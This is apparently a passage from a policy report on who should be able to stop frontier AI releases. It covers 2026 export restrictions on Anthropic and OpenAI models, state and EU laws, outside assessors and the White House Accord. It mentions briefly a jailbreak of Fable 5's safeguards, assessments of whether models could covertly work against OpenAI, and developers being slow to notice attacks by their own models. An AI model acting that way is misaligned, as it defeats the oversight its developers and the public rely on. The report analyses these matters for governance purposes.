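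Members of Congress from both parties wanted to know what standard the government had applied. In a letter of 18 June, published by Rep. Liccardo's office as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5* (2026), four of them asked whether other models had the same ability, whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem, and what would persuade Commerce to withdraw the order. A company would need answers to these questions to comply with such a rule in advance.

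### The limits on GPT-5.6

The government restricted OpenAI's next model without a formal order. On 26 June, OpenAI announced that it was offering GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, at the government's request, and had told officials who the partners were. Altman told staff that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis", according to The Decoder's summary of a report by The Information. After OpenAI had shared its plan with senior officials, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick phoned Altman and warned him not to proceed without approval from more agencies.

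OpenAI complied but objected to making the arrangement permanent. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), it argued that the process kept the best tools from businesses, cyber defenders and foreign partners. Altman accepted the need for extensive testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers". Anthropic had picked its own customers for Mythos Preview two months earlier, and the organisations it turned away could not appeal either.

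| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| **Form** | Licence requirement in a private letter | Request that OpenAI accepted |
| **Reason** | National security, after a report of a way round Fable 5's safeguards | National security, especially cyber risks |
| **Outside users during the restriction** | None at first, then some US organisations for Mythos 5 | A small group of partners |
| **Duration** | 12 to 30 June | From 26 June; Altman hoped for a wider release a couple of weeks later |
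| **Developer's own use** | Foreign staff needed a licence | No reported limit |

After this, neither company could treat the June framework as fully voluntary. Kessler told Congress that developers now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they did not follow the framework.

### Laws in California, New York and the EU

Legislators have mostly required developers to report risks rather than ask permission. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires much the same reports before a public release as SB 53, the California law described earlier. An earlier version of the act would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the state removed this ban in the final amendments.

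Under the AI Act, the European Commission can restrict the sale of a general-purpose model in the EU or order its developer to withdraw it.

| Law | Can it stop a release? | Does it reach internal use? |
|---|---|---|
| **SB 53 (California)** | No, although the state can fine a developer that breaks the reporting rules | Partly: large developers must assess catastrophic risks from internal use and send the state regular summaries |
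| **RAISE Act (New York), as amended** | No, although the state can fine developers | Partly, through similar reports to the state |
| **AI Act (EU)** | Yes, within the EU market | Only to a limited extent: a model used purely for internal research is largely outside the Act |

Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, developers should also describe how they have used a model internally, including to develop or test other models. But Charnock and colleagues found that neither the code nor SB 53 specifies what a developer must disclose about such use. California receives its summaries every quarter, so it could learn about a model like Anthropic's Model 2 before the public does, but it can't order the company to stop using the model.

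The AI Futures Project worries that these laws could do harm by making public release slower than internal use. It has the same concern about holding companies liable for damage, since misuse by customers produces more obvious legal claims than a company's own research does. The attack on Hugging Face weakens the point about liability, because it gave an outsider a clear grievance against a developer that had released nothing. The broader concern is reasonable, because a company that must file a report before selling a model, but not before its staff use it, has one more reason to keep it private.

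Congress is considering further powers. *AI models are escaping their cages*, from Rep. Lieu's office, describes a bill that would require frontier developers to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down their models in an emergency. Another bill would require them to report dangerous abilities and safety incidents to the Commerce Department within seven days. The reporting requirement would include discoveries made before release, so it could apply to internal models that the state laws barely cover.

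### Outside evaluators and the White House Accord

Evaluators can tell a developer that it is wrong, but they usually can't stop it. For example, METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report and found the evidence too weak to support the report's conclusion about automated research. But METR published its review on 8 May, a month after Anthropic had announced the more capable Mythos Preview and given it to partners. The review could improve the next report, but it came too late to affect that decision.

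On 29 September, six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

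OpenAI cited the accord in November when it announced agreements with four assessors.

| Assessor | What it will examine |
|---|---|
| **Apollo Research** | Whether selected models, some of them unreleased, could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would detect this |
| **METR** | Alignment and monitoring, in two assessments of OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run |
| **Transluce** | What OpenAI's alignment tests miss after training |
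| **Goodfire** | Models during training, to help find and correct faults |

ITPro reported that, depending on the task, the assessors can see source code, training data, monitoring systems and unfinished versions of a model, and can question the engineers. They can therefore examine internal models much more closely than customers or most regulators can. They also start during training, which addresses the complaint that METR's review of Anthropic came too late.

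OpenAI chose the assessors and defined their tasks, and it has given none of them the power to block a release or a training run. Goodfire will publish its discoveries, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, so its work is closer to technical help than to an audit. The agreements would be stronger if OpenAI had to wait for the findings before deploying a model, even internally, and publicly explain any disagreement with them.

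### The case for leaving the choice with developers

Developers know their models best. They have the training records and the failed tests, and their engineers can often tell a serious jailbreak from a trivial one. The Fable 5 episode supports this argument. If Anthropic's tests are right, officials shut down a product used by hundreds of millions of people because it could do something that much weaker models could also do. Anthropic argued that the same standard would halt nearly all new releases, since no company can prevent every jailbreak.

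Speed is a weaker argument for letting the company decide. A company can withdraw a model within minutes, whereas agencies usually need time to gather evidence and consult one another. Yet the government acted three days after Fable 5's launch by skipping the usual steps. Kessler confirmed that Commerce had not conducted an interagency review and said that none was required.

The best argument for letting developers decide is that it is dangerous to give the state this power. A government that can cut off a model by private letter can punish a company it dislikes or reward one that cooperates. The Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to provide its models for domestic mass surveillance and autonomous warfare, and The Decoder suggests that this dispute contributed to the order. Nobody has shown that it did, but outsiders could not rule it out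 because Commerce published neither its evidence nor a standard. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, whose author supports AI oversight, called export control the "least answerable instrument" available to the administration.

State control could also concentrate power instead of limiting it. Officials who decide which customers can use a model may keep the best version for their own agencies, and they have reasons to hide that from the public.

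### The case for a public power to stop a release

The argument about state abuse applies mostly to secret and improvised power. Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises Rozenshtein's view that the US can treat frontier AI as a national security asset but has no coherent law on when it should. Congress could write a law that names the dangers that justify an order, requires officials to give their evidence, sets a deadline for review and lets the company appeal. Anthropic supports a power of this kind, provided the process is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It repeated its request for such a process after the government restored its products.

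Developers know their models best, so they should have to supply the evidence, but they should not judge it alone. They have misjudged their own systems even with full access, and both OpenAI and Anthropic were slow to notice attacks by their own models. An outside body would also make mistakes, but it would not lose revenue by blocking a release. It might be too cautious, because voters notice a disaster more readily than a medicine that arrived late, so it should be required to count the benefits of release.

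Such a body would also need authority over internal use, or a company that was refused permission to release a model could still use the model to help develop its successor. The body would need a single decision-maker, too. Lutnick's demand that OpenAI get approval from more agencies shows how easily a review can turn into a set of vetoes, and each veto increases the chance of blocking a safe model.

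Even a well-designed American regulator would be deciding for people in other countries. Foreign customers had no representation in Washington when they lost access to Fable 5 in June, and they would have been exposed to its risks if the safeguards had failed. Bostrom and colleagues warn that obeying national laws can move the unilateralist's curse from companies to countries, because the government with the most favorable view of a technology is the most likely to allow it.
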